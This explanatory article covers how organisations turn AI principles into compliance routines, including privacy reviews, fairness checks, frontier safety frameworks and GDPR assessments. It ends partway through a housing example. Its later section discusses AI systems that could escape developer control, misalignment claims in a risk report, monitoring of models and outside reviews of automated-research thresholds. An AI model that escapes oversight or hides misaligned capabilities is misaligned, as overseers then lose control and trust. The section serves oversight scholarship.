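# What happens to AI principles when industries translate them into existing compliance routines

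## AI principles, compliance routines and what can happen between them

AI principles are short published statements of values, such as fairness, transparency and accountability, that are meant to guide how artificial intelligence is made and used. Since about 2018, technology companies, governments, professional societies and international bodies have issued many of them. Most are not legally binding, and few contain instructions that a programmer or product manager could follow.

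Many of the organisations that adopt such principles already have staff and paperwork for related problems. Banks check the mathematical models they use for lending, makers of medical devices keep files of hazards, drug companies run quality systems, and companies in Europe write assessments before they process personal data in risky ways. A firm that newly commits to fairness will often assign that principle to the department that does this work. Translation means turning the principle into the categories, documents and tests of a compliance routine. The result may be weaker than the principle or address something slightly different, and occasionally it has more force.

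### What the guidelines agree on

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI and sorted the principles into eleven values. Private companies had issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18, and 88% dated from after 2016. Five of the values appeared in more than half of the documents, but none appeared in all 84.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | What issuers variously meant by it |
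|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Disclosing source code, data use, limitations or likely impact; explaining decisions in plain language |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Avoiding bias or discrimination; inclusion; fair access to AI; a right to appeal or redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Safety and security; preventing bodily harm, discrimination or loss of privacy |
| Responsibility | 60 | Settling legal liability; acting with integrity; protecting people from harm by reporting it |
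| Privacy | 47 | A value to uphold or a legal right; often simply data protection and data security |

Jobin and colleagues found that organisations issuing AI principles disagreed about what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom and what they applied to, and how to carry them out. On transparency, companies mostly proposed technical solutions, while data protection offices and non-profit organisations proposed audits. Company documents mentioned discrimination, which has a settled legal meaning in many countries, much less often than fairness or bias. Few issuers defined responsibility, and those that named a responsible party variously chose developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Some demands also conflict. For example, collecting more data from more varied sources may reduce bias, but it is hard to reconcile with giving people control over their own data.

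Some concerns received little coverage in AI principles before any company tried to translate them. Sustainability appeared in 14 documents, and solidarity, which covers the effect of AI on jobs and the sharing of its benefits, appeared in six.

*From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) compared several of the best-known sets of AI principles, including the OECD's and one from Beijing, and found enough overlap to call it a consensus, though a fragile one. The sets use different terms, so nobody can be sure that the same word means the same thing in each, and because the principles have no legal force, a company or country can switch sets when it suits. The number of sets has since grown to more than 160, according to *Responsible AI* (2026). Interpretations can also vary within a company. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025)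 describes how units of the same company may interpret fairness or transparency differently depending on region or sector, even under a common corporate policy. Whoever turns a principle into a compliance form therefore also chooses, knowingly or not, which of its meanings the company will use.

### Why principles work better in medicine

Medicine has long been guided by four abstract principles (respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice), and the AI guidelines closely resemble them. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) compared the two fields and doubted that the resemblance would help much, because medicine has supports for its principles that AI development lacks.

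Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to act in the patient's interest. Software developers have no equivalent of a patient. The people a sentencing or insurance system scores are often not its customers, and the company that builds it owes its main duty to shareholders. Mittelstadt concludes that balancing public and private interests can be a joint effort in medicine but becomes a competition in AI.

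Doctors also have a long record of failures to learn from. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on people, and abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to American rules on research in the 1970s. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable history to draw on when deciding what a good developer does.

Medicine also has proven methods for translating principles into practice. Ethics committees, licensing boards and hospital policies convert the principles into rules for particular cases. Clinicians seldom reason from the principles directly, because the policies already contain them. Mittelstadt found nothing equivalent in AI. He also argues that each step from "fairness" to a line in a specification requires a new choice of values, and that wide agreement on the principle does not justify those choices. This applies to every industry, so two firms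 can sign the same document and build incompatible systems.

The remaining difference between medicine and computing is punishment. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose their licence, whereas someone expelled from one of the main computing associations may go on working as before. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that professional codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

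Mittelstadt's diagnosis is partly out of date, since he wrote before the EU passed a general AI law and firms have since hired people for this work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies and finds that fairness testing, which individual enthusiasts once improvised, now often has dedicated staff and a standing procedure, though training and support remain patchy. The diagnosis also fits less well in industries such as banking and pharmaceuticals, where firms have faced inspectors and penalties for decades. A principle that enters such a firm through its compliance department gains a method and somebody who can punish violations, both of which Mittelstadt found missing. It still lacks an equivalent of the patient in medicine, because regulators designed each routine to protect particular people, who may not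 be the people the AI system harms.

### The parts of a compliance routine

A compliance routine is a standing procedure, with set documents, roles and checks, by which an organisation shows that it meets a law, standard or internal rule. Typically, a bank's routine for suspected money laundering starts with a trigger, such as a cash deposit above a set size. An employee fills in a form, and a compliance officer usually owns the case. The test is whether the customer's dealings match known signs of laundering. Someone with authority then signs off on a decision to report the customer or close the file. Months later, an inspector from the bank's regulator may review the case, and the bank can be fined heavily if the file is in poor order.

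Gesser, Yannett and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, use the history of anti-money-laundering compliance in *Why Ethical AI Initiatives Need Help from Corporate Compliance* to argue that companies should move much of their AI ethics work into compliance. They write that the ethical case against hiding criminals' cash was clear when the United States passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, yet most banks had no sophisticated process for detecting it through the 1970s and much of the 1980s. Congress required procedures in 1986. In their account, banks then built them quickly because the rules had become specific, every competitor carried the same burden, and compliance staff had the expertise and standing to insist that the rules be followed.

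Compliance advisers wrote the paper, and its history supports a slightly weaker conclusion than the one they draw. The banks acted when a statute forced them to, so their case is evidence for the effect of a law and a routine together. Voluntary AI principles reach compliance departments without a statute behind them.

Still, staff, budget, authority and familiarity are strong practical reasons to reuse existing routines. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) follows a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles as it prepared for the EU AI Act. As the company's AI governance officer, Jarvers had both inside access and a personal stake. Management allowed 90 minutes of the team's time for a workshop, which Jarvers fitted into an already planned strategy meeting. Seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements compete with product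 improvements for time and resources. Afterwards, the company entered the resulting tasks as tickets in the project software its developers already used.

Authority matters more in large firms. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people who worked on ethics in technology companies. They report that these workers struggled to get a hearing in firms centred on product launches, had little to show managers who reward measurable results, lost their contacts whenever the company reorganised its teams, and took a personal risk when they raised concerns. A compliance officer with a mandatory form and a veto is in a much better position.

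How many existing compliance routines a firm can reuse depends on its industry. The interviews in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) cover a bank with an explicit policy requiring human involvement in every AI system, and service companies with no outside regulator that were still writing their rules after nearly everyone had begun using AI tools.

### From principle to form, step by step

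A hypothetical company sells a customer-service chatbot and has published five principles. Translation begins when someone chooses one of them to act on, say fairness, and looks for the nearest category that the company already has. Its quality department tracks defects, so unfair answers become a kind of defect. Someone then restates the concern in the department's terms, so that "people who write in non-standard English get worse help" becomes "the error rate differs between user groups". The department sets a test, perhaps that the gap must stay under two percentage points, and records that the chatbot passed.

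The company can lose part of the concern at any of these points. It never chooses some principles and never thinks of some harms. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking, a field where nearly everyone has a moral purpose. One of them worked on investigations that link visa, travel and financial records. When asked whether demographic indicators might lead to profiling by nationality or race, this participant had almost nothing to say, and nobody had debated the concern.

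When a company fits an AI principle into the nearest existing compliance category, whole questions can be left out. A defect is a fault in a product, so a quality department that sorts problems as defects has no category for whether the company should replace its human agents with a chatbot at all.

Restating the concern can change whom it is about. Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe software that sorts a company's suppliers into low, medium and high risk of forced labour. Harm to workers mattered most once it had become a legal, financial or reputational risk to the buyer. One interviewee pointed out that a buyer can reduce its own risk by avoiding a dubious supplier, which may do nothing for the people who work there.

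The test narrows the concern further, and the new value choices that Mittelstadt describes are hardest to see at this step. Allowing a gap of two percentage points is a decision about how much worse the service may be for some customers than for others, even though it looks like an engineering tolerance. The test covers only the groups that the company can identify in its data, and customers who gave up after one bad answer may not be counted.

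Compliance records usually show that a system passed a test but leave out disagreements about it, such as a colleague's view that the threshold was too loose. If the test is required only at launch, nobody repeats it when the company changes the underlying model.

### Four outcomes and a test of substance

Four things can happen to a concern in translation, and one translation may produce several of them at once.

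A compliance routine preserves a principle's concern when it covers what the principle was about. In the start-up that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied, transparency included a duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. The team audited its product and found that the names, icons and opening messages already made this clear.

A compliance routine narrows a concern when it covers only part of it. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees, who works with dark-web intelligence, turned responsible AI into a procedure of labelling, auditing and validating data, with spot checks for bias. These checks are useful for judging whether the outputs are reliable, but they do not address whether anyone should have collected the data.

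A concern is dropped when the compliance routine has no place for it. Gesser and colleagues recommend this for some AI principles. They would include non-discrimination, privacy, transparency and human oversight in the compliance programme but leave out human dignity, shared prosperity, broad benefit and limiting job losses. They argue that the omitted principles are too vague to apply consistently and mostly not legally required, so including them could discredit the rest. They say companies should pursue these principles by other means, but do not specify which.

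A compliance routine adds something to an AI principle when it brings a check or power that the principle lacked. In September 2024 the US Justice Department revised its guidance to federal prosecutors on judging corporate compliance programmes. Debevoise's *DOJ Updates Guidance on Corporate Compliance Programs to Include AI Risk Management* (2024) explains that prosecutors should now consider what technology a company uses, including AI, and whether it has assessed the risks. This gives prosecutors a reason to examine a company's use of AI, which a list of AI values does not.

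These outcomes describe what happens to the concern on paper. Whether it matters to anyone depends on its substance, meaning a change in what an organisation builds, tests, releases or stops, or a right someone can enforce, that an observer can trace to the translated principle. A concern can be kept on paper without having substance. The start-up kept the duty to disclose AI, but its product already met that duty, so the work consisted of writing that down and changed nothing for users. A narrowed concern can still have substance if the small part that remains delays a release.

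Another team in Do-Ngoc and Carmel's study provides a clear example of substance. It built a screening tool for workers who might be victims of exploitation. Frontline practitioners favoured collecting photographs to tell apart people with similar names. The developers weighed this benefit against the harm the pictures might do to workers, and left the photographs out. The decision came from the team's own deliberation. An ordinary routine could easily have missed it, because files describe what a system contains, and a decision not to collect something is lost unless somebody writes it down.

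It is often difficult to trace a change to its cause. The start-up also installed software that logs each step its AI takes, as the AI Act requires of high-risk systems. Its developers had wanted such a tool anyway, to investigate errors that customers reported, so it is uncertain how much the legal requirement contributed to the change.

### Decoupling and symbolic compliance

Sociologists of organisations use the term decoupling for the gap between an organisation's formal policies and what it does. The idea goes back to John Meyer and Brian Rowan's 1977 work on why organisations adopt formal structures that outsiders expect and then do not fully integrate them into their operations. Ali, Christin and colleagues applied it to AI ethics in technology firms. Symbolic compliance, a related idea, means adopting policies, roles and documents that look like compliance without changing the practice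 they are meant to govern. Neither requires bad faith, which cruder accusations of ethics-washing assume. For example, a company can sincerely hire an ethics officer and then give the officer no say over launches.

The start-up held a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate shows that an organisation has processes, but it did not by itself make developers aware of what the law would require of each product. When the team ranked 14 requirements drawn from the AI Act, it rated technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management as high effort and low impact. The developers thought that the documentation and formal risk management mainly served auditors. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos expect people to treat such duties as box-ticking, although they accept that outsiders cannot supervise a company without evidence.

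Regulation alone does not solve the problem. In the few studies that Deng and colleagues found of already regulated fields such as finance, hiring and healthcare, organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the support or expert staff to do it. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that mounting regulatory pressure makes visible governance structures grow faster than real control over AI systems, but the paper offers this as a proposition to test and has no data of its own. The problem becomes more serious if courts and regulators come to accept companies' own compliance structures as the meaning of the law, a process known as legal endogeneity.

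## Technology companies: AI reviews attached to privacy, security and quality checks

Technology companies published many of the best-known AI principles, but for most of the time since then, no regulator has inspected their AI systems the way regulators inspect banks and drug makers. They did have internal reviews, which a team at a large software company usually has to pass before releasing a product or an important feature. The privacy review covers the personal data the product will collect, the security review looks for ways an attacker could get in, and the accessibility review checks that people with disabilities can use it. Product teams also track measures of quality such as error rates and run A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on samples of users, before releasing a change to everyone. Companies that started to act on their AI principles often added the new work to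 these checks.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) gives a detailed account of how this went. Between February and July 2023, the researchers interviewed 26 people at eight companies in the United States who worked on reducing harm from their employer's AI products, or had done so in the previous three years. Most were engineers or product managers, and 18 worked at companies with at least 80,000 employees. Half came from social media companies and half from firms that sell technology to other businesses. The title plays on "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the smallest version of a product worth releasing. The researchers did not recruit lawyers, policy staff or product teams, so their account gives one side of a negotiation.

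### From optional advice to a required review

An AI ethics team typically started with staff but no product to work on. One interviewee recalled a team with its own managers, engineers and designers that had to search the company for products. Access depended on the goodwill of product teams, and those that agreed were often the ones whose members cared about fairness and had time to spare.

Some companies later turned this advice into a review procedure. The review was optional at first, and ethics staff spent their time persuading teams to take part. It became compulsory once senior managers backed it. At one company, teams had to complete the AI review before release, along with the privacy, accessibility and security reviews. Product teams knew the review was coming, so they had to think about possible harms earlier.

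Where such a review existed, legal and policy staff flagged high-risk products. The product team then wrote a risk assessment and supplied its test results, including fairness measures and benchmark comparisons. Named people had to approve each stage, and interviewees said some senior managers read the documents closely enough to ask whether a team had picked its data to look good. The ethics staff reviewed the file and asked for changes. The team had to make the essential ones before release and could schedule slower ones for a later version.

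A company also needs to know which AI systems it has before it can review them. Several interviewees had to start by listing the models and their data, uses and owners. They found the documentation poor or missing, and in some cases the original developers had left and nobody understood a model from end to end. The published principles rarely mention an inventory.

An AI review attached to privacy, security and quality checks is close to a bank's compliance routine, with a trigger, a form, an owner and a sign-off. But it has no outside inspector, and the reviewers often have no veto. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures joined a major launch three months before the shipping date and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

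### Fairness questions on the privacy form

Some staff who could not get their own review added their questions to someone else's. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied 23 practitioners from 17 companies through interviews and workshops in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*. They call this tactic piggybacking, a term from earlier research on sustainability and social justice work inside companies.

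Their clearest case is a data scientist who wrote checklists to help product teams notice racial bias in AI features. The company turned the checklists down several times. Its privacy team already had a ten-question form, the privacy impact assessment, which every product team had to complete before a launch, and a colleague suggested adding a set of fairness questions to it. Once the questions were part of a required form, nobody had to persuade teams to answer them. People from other teams began to get in touch to say they wanted to work on fairness too.

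A product manager at another company did much the same, adding small things to the privacy practice because colleagues there already accepted that privacy mattered. AI practitioners also rank privacy first among their concerns in surveys, which makes privacy reviews a natural place to add AI checks. Attaching AI checks to an existing review therefore gives them its reach, deadline and authority for very little extra work.

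Both people who used the tactic had doubts about it and hoped for a separate fairness assessment eventually, once more of the company supported it. The data scientist thought the arrangement might not last and wanted senior managers to fund proper fairness work. The data scientist also wanted someone to work out where privacy and fairness conflict, instead of quietly including one with the other.

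Fairness testing and privacy review conflict most obviously over data. To check whether its system works equally well for different ethnic groups, a company needs to know which users belong to which group, and a privacy reviewer has good reason to object to collecting that information. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed people facing this problem, some of whom used language, region or postal code as a stand-in for group membership. One social media company devised a measure that reduced differences between individual users overall, in the hope that differences between demographic groups would also shrink. They may well do so, but the measure doesn't identify groups, so it cannot show which ones are still worse off.

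A compulsory question also requires only that a team answer it. The data scientist reported two benefits, awareness and allies, which are worth having but are not yet a change to a product.

Practitioners also took advantage of engineers' respect for numbers. The product manager who had added to the privacy practice scored each model from 1 to 10, and gave low scores to models that came with no analysis of fairness or explainability. "Engineers, they just don't like low scores," the manager said. As described, the score rewards a team for doing an analysis, regardless of the results. Another product manager said that figures from fairness toolkits made it much easier to talk to data scientists, but were often inaccurate proxies for the harm and left out much of what fairness meant.

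Quality methods preserved more of the concern for fairness when the team discussed the results together. The manager who gave the scores also used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a product can fail and the effects of each failure. The whole team reviewed the model's false positives and false negatives for each use of the product. For every step in building the model, the product team set a fairness requirement and the engineers supplied a specific guideline for meeting it.

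Most of this work was unofficial. Few of the organisations counted fairness work in annual staff evaluations, and practitioners wrote training material in their spare time. Colleagues tended to expect fairness work to be done once. When a designer scheduled another fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether the team hadn't already done that and found the answer.

### Three arguments that move product teams

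Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measurement rarely interferes with a product team's plans, while a fix can delay a launch or remove a feature. One company built a fairness measure into its A/B testing platform, so engineers saw it beside the business figures whenever they tested a change. An interviewee said that getting people to act on the measure was a separate matter from getting it included.

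Ethics staff got product teams to act mainly by presenting their concerns as regulatory problems, quality problems or responses to a public crisis.

Regulation was the most effective argument. One interviewee said a single lawyer can override any amount of disagreement among executives by calling something a legal requirement. The argument works because the harm is no longer speculative. The company faces a specific regulator, a possible lawsuit and damage to its reputation. Laws on privacy and civil rights had led some companies to set up dedicated teams to document models or to reduce unfairness in how their systems deliver advertisements. Proposed laws could have a similar effect.

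Under the quality argument, an ethical fault is a defect that users will notice. Toxic or invented chatbot answers drive customers away, so fixing them is good business. A product manager at a social media company said that racial bias in what creators earn on the platform would damage customers' trust in it. Some staff used this language to avoid arguments about values, but interviewees at several companies sincerely equated ethical AI with a product that works consistently for each user and does what it is meant to do.

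During elections, public unrest or press scandals, ethics staff briefly gained unusual power, and product teams let them make large changes to models quickly. Some of this work continued afterwards. For example, one engineer's method for distinguishing types of sensitive content during high-risk periods grew into a broader project on sensitive content.

Each of these arguments came with something that a list of AI values lacks, such as a legal penalty, a performance target or an urgent order from senior management. The arguments also determined which values companies put into practice.

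### What the three arguments leave out

A product manager who worked on fairness said there is "virtually no way" to get work started on a problem if it carries no legal risk in the near or medium term and fixing it would clearly make the product perform worse.

Work on explainability and user agency, meaning people's ability to understand and control what a system does to them, suffered. One participant had worked on transparency and explainability until the team moved to legal compliance. Interviewees in that position said compliance took over many of their team's goals and left explainability and user agency short of staff. One thought the team was now meeting its responsibilities to the company and its regulators but not to the people who would use the products.

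Presenting harms as quality problems worked poorly when the harms affected small groups, because companies measure quality across all their users. One engineer wanted to improve the local community content that helps people take part in civic life, but the product team resisted because such a "little sliver of content" would not change its main metrics. Staff also worried that spending months on something that affected few people would hurt their own evaluations.

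Reducing risk could itself do harm. A simple way to stop a system from insulting a minority is to block outputs that contain the minority's name, but the system then behaves as if these people did not exist. At one social media company, leaders wanted to cut political and civic content across the board to make the platform more entertaining. An integrity team intervened and distinguished the civic discussion that had social value from the rest.

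Where the arguments partly applied, teams bargained. Before the release of a generative AI product, an ethics team recommended restricting certain sensitive inputs and outputs that people might misuse. The product team refused to change one function that it considered an exciting selling point, but accepted the more cautious advice for other parts of the system. Several interviewees who worked on generative AI said that people inside the company had already known about problems that were widely reported after a release.

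The reviews made a substantive difference in a limited area. They led to product changes that interviewees could name, but how often this happened is much less clear. Many interviewees admitted that they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions. Quite a few also thought product managers should decide and saw their own job as supplying good information, so the gap was not simply the result of reformers being blocked. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest measuring the gap by counting how often a bias measure in the A/B testing platform exceeds its limit and the company approves the update anyway. A company could easily collect that figure, which would be better evidence of how its fairness principle works in practice than the existence of the measure.

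Ahlawat and colleagues expected regulation with penalties to widen the concerns that companies act on. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos's study of a start-up is a small test of this, since the staff went through requirements taken from the EU AI Act. They report that the developers still judged each requirement by whom it helped. The developers thought duties that served users or themselves, such as telling customers about product changes, were worth the effort. Formal risk management seemed to them a rigid duplicate of the risk-spotting they already did while debugging and reviewing code. Some requirements confused them. The team builds on other companies' models and trains none of its own, so it struggled to see what the data governance duties required of it.

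The workshop did shift attitudes. One participant wrote afterwards that governance now looked "less like a necessary evil" and could overlap with improving the product. That is encouraging, but the participants had just attended a session led by the company's own AI governance officer. The law was also still a future concern for them, because their current products did not count as high-risk. Even so, the case suggests that the quality argument still persuades developers once a statute is in place. The statute adds requirements, and developers put most effort into the ones they would have defended anyway.

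### What became routine, and what stayed low priority

The interviews for *Minimum Viable Ethics* date from 2023, early in the spread of generative AI. A 2026 review of 161 empirical studies by Deng and colleagues covers research published up to August 2025 and helps show how much has changed since.

The review confirms that the procedures have spread. Some teams now test routinely for fairness, and they also look for bias in the training data while they are still defining the problem. Before 2022, documentation was often missing, and writing it was not rewarded. Some practitioners now have performance targets that include documentation, and some companies keep internal databases of failures that users report. Several studies found that voluntary company guidelines had become compulsory checklists backed by internal audits.

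Much of the evidence for this trend compares different people at different times. A 2024 survey, for example, found more practitioners who considered fairness important than a 2019 study had, but the paper acknowledges that the two samples and designs differed. Stronger evidence comes from Vaast's interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Recruitment may also exaggerate the trend. Researchers can now interview people in specialised responsible AI jobs that hardly existed in 2019, and the companies that create such jobs are the most likely to have procedures.

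Low priority has been a much more persistent problem. More than 120 of the 161 studies, from the earliest to the latest, report that companies put responsible AI work behind other AI development. Staff described teams that were too small and product teams' deadlines that left time only for superficial bias checks. Leaders resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had the most trouble because they put survival first.

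These findings are compatible. A fairness test can be both routine and low priority if a company requires it for every launch but doesn't give the people who run it the time or authority to act on the result.

Practitioners in many of the studies worried that their work was turning into box-ticking or even ethics-washing. Lack of expertise makes this more likely. In a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the ones they picked to argue that their model was fair. A team that runs more tests has more favourable results to choose from, so the number of tests is weak evidence of fairness. The tools also focus on a model's outputs and offer much less help with earlier decisions, such as which problem the model should solve and who labels the data.

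The regulatory argument from *Minimum Viable Ethics* also appears in other studies the review covers. Practitioners won support by pointing to expected regulation, customers who asked for explanations, and the company's long-term reputation. Several papers warned that companies that justify ethics by profit may use it selectively or treat it as branding.

The methods behind these findings limit the conclusions they support. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies with an average of 27 participants. Three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. The literature therefore mostly reports what practitioners say happens, and very little of it follows a review through to the released product. Participants came mostly from Western countries, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Five of the review's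 nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all of them have published studies of the kind they review, so they know the field well but also have a stake in it.

Most of the studies also examined older kinds of AI that predict or classify. Few looked at generative AI, and the authors say researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

### New frameworks for severe risks

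Those companies faced concerns that no existing review covered. A privacy form deals with personal data, and a quality measure picks up errors that affect many users. Neither addresses an AI system that could help someone make a biological weapon, escape its developers' control, or speed up AI research so much that safety work cannot keep pace. The companies therefore wrote new documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks.

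Such a framework typically lists a few capabilities that would make severe harm possible and sets a threshold for each. The developer commits to testing its models against the thresholds and describes the safeguards it will have in place when a model crosses one, such as filters against misuse or stronger protection against theft of the model. This is much more specific than a principle like "AI should be safe". Unlike a fairness question on a privacy form, the test is designed for the concern itself and does not have to fit another department's category.

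Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports under its policy. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the part on misalignment, meaning AI systems that act on aims their developers did not intend, rests on eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour. Other sections cover the limits of the argument, the monitoring of models that Anthropic's own staff use, the review that takes place before staff may use a new model, and Claude's own review of the assessment. Although Anthropic wrote its framework from scratch, the report takes a form already used in safety cases, the structured arguments that operators of offshore platforms and railways make to their regulators.

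Laws have begun to turn these voluntary documents into filings. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In the European Union, developers that sign the safety chapter of the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on each model that carries systemic risk. Under these rules an authority can question developers, but the developers still decide much of the content, including their own thresholds. A company with a vague threshold will find it easier to comply than one with a precise threshold.

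Anthropic's threshold for AI research is fairly precise. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions in the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects that its models' overall capabilities are advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that AI's automation of the research, rather than more computing power or other inputs, plausibly explains the speedup. In November 2026, outsiders tested whether Anthropic had applied the threshold correctly.

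### Whether the thresholds bind

The outsiders were from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. It reaches its own conclusions but relies on the companies' cooperation, including free access to their models.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's treatment of this risk in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The evidence included a survey on the use of Anthropic's models. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed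 up research substantially before automating it fully. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research before the next report came out, and the August report lists this among the policy changes.

The public version of the August report said there was acceleration, but "not yet by a factor of 2", just under the threshold. METR also had access to a private version, which gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

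In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the report's 15 July models was low. But it thought it plausible that these models had already crossed what it called the company's early warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published a broader assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and was giving her own view, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

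That conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because the range includes values well below two. The baselines may also differ. METR compared the present with a period that ran to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the time before AI contributed much. If AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, METR's comparison would understate the acceleration as the policy defines it.

At the start of November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the amended S-1 of 10 November, it reported that it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one.

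The sequence supports using thresholds in one respect, because outsiders could check a number. METR could argue over whether 1.97 should count as two, which would not have been possible with a promise to develop AI responsibly. The S-1 also had a legal force that the framework lacked, since investors can sue a company over false statements in it. It is less clear why Anthropic made the amendment. It came five days after METR's reviews, but the company attributed it to its own expectations, and its lawyers had separate reasons to be careful with a document addressed to investors.

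Anthropic controlled the evidence throughout. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This may be a good reason, particularly for a company worried about the pace of AI, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the main point. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

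These terms were better than those for a smaller review two weeks earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could veto the whole review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected different terms in future, after Anthropic's announcement about independent evaluators.

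Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that can appoint members of its board, provides another check. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust may request an external review of the risk report but had not done so for the August one. For that report, METR worked by agreement with Anthropic, whereas an inspector in banking or medicine does not need the firm's invitation.

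## Privacy law: AI concerns handled as data protection

Companies that assign their AI principles to an existing department often choose the privacy office. *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* reports that 68% of privacy professionals have taken on responsibility for AI governance. The figure comes from the 2025-26 salary survey by the IAPP, the main international association of privacy professionals. The survey counts people, so it doesn't show how many companies put the privacy office in charge. The IAPP also trains and certifies people in AI governance, so it benefits from the trend it measures. Its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* found that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, including over 85% of those that already used AI.

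Companies have practical reasons for handling AI concerns as data protection. Most AI systems that affect people process data about them, so the privacy team will probably see those systems anyway. European regulators can also fine companies that ignore privacy law. According to the IAPP, companies commonly add questions about AI to their existing privacy documents, much as the data scientist with the rejected bias checklists did.

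Privacy also ranked first in all four surveys of AI practitioners' priorities that Deng and colleagues compared, which they link to the influence of existing privacy law. Fairness and transparency ranked fairly high in the surveys by Jakesch and colleagues (2022) and Khan and colleagues (2023), but lower than reliability, safety, accountability and accessibility in two later ones. The samples differed, so this may not be a trend. Jakesch and colleagues also surveyed the American public, who gave privacy even more weight than practitioners did.

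Privacy teams have few people to spare for the extra work. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its *State of Privacy 2026* report and found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year.

### An impact assessment for one AI system

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Article 35 lists some cases where an assessment is always required, including the systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, if it leads to decisions that significantly affect them. A company with a data protection officer must also ask that officer for advice. Regulators can fine a company that skips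 the assessment up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Suppose a private company manages social housing for a city and has more applicants than flats. It wants to train a system on past tenants' payment records to predict which applicants will fall behind with the rent. Applicants with a low predicted risk would get flats first.

The company starts the assessment by describing the processing and its purpose. It lists the data it would use, such as income, debts and previous addresses, and records where each item came from, who will receive it and how long the company will keep it.

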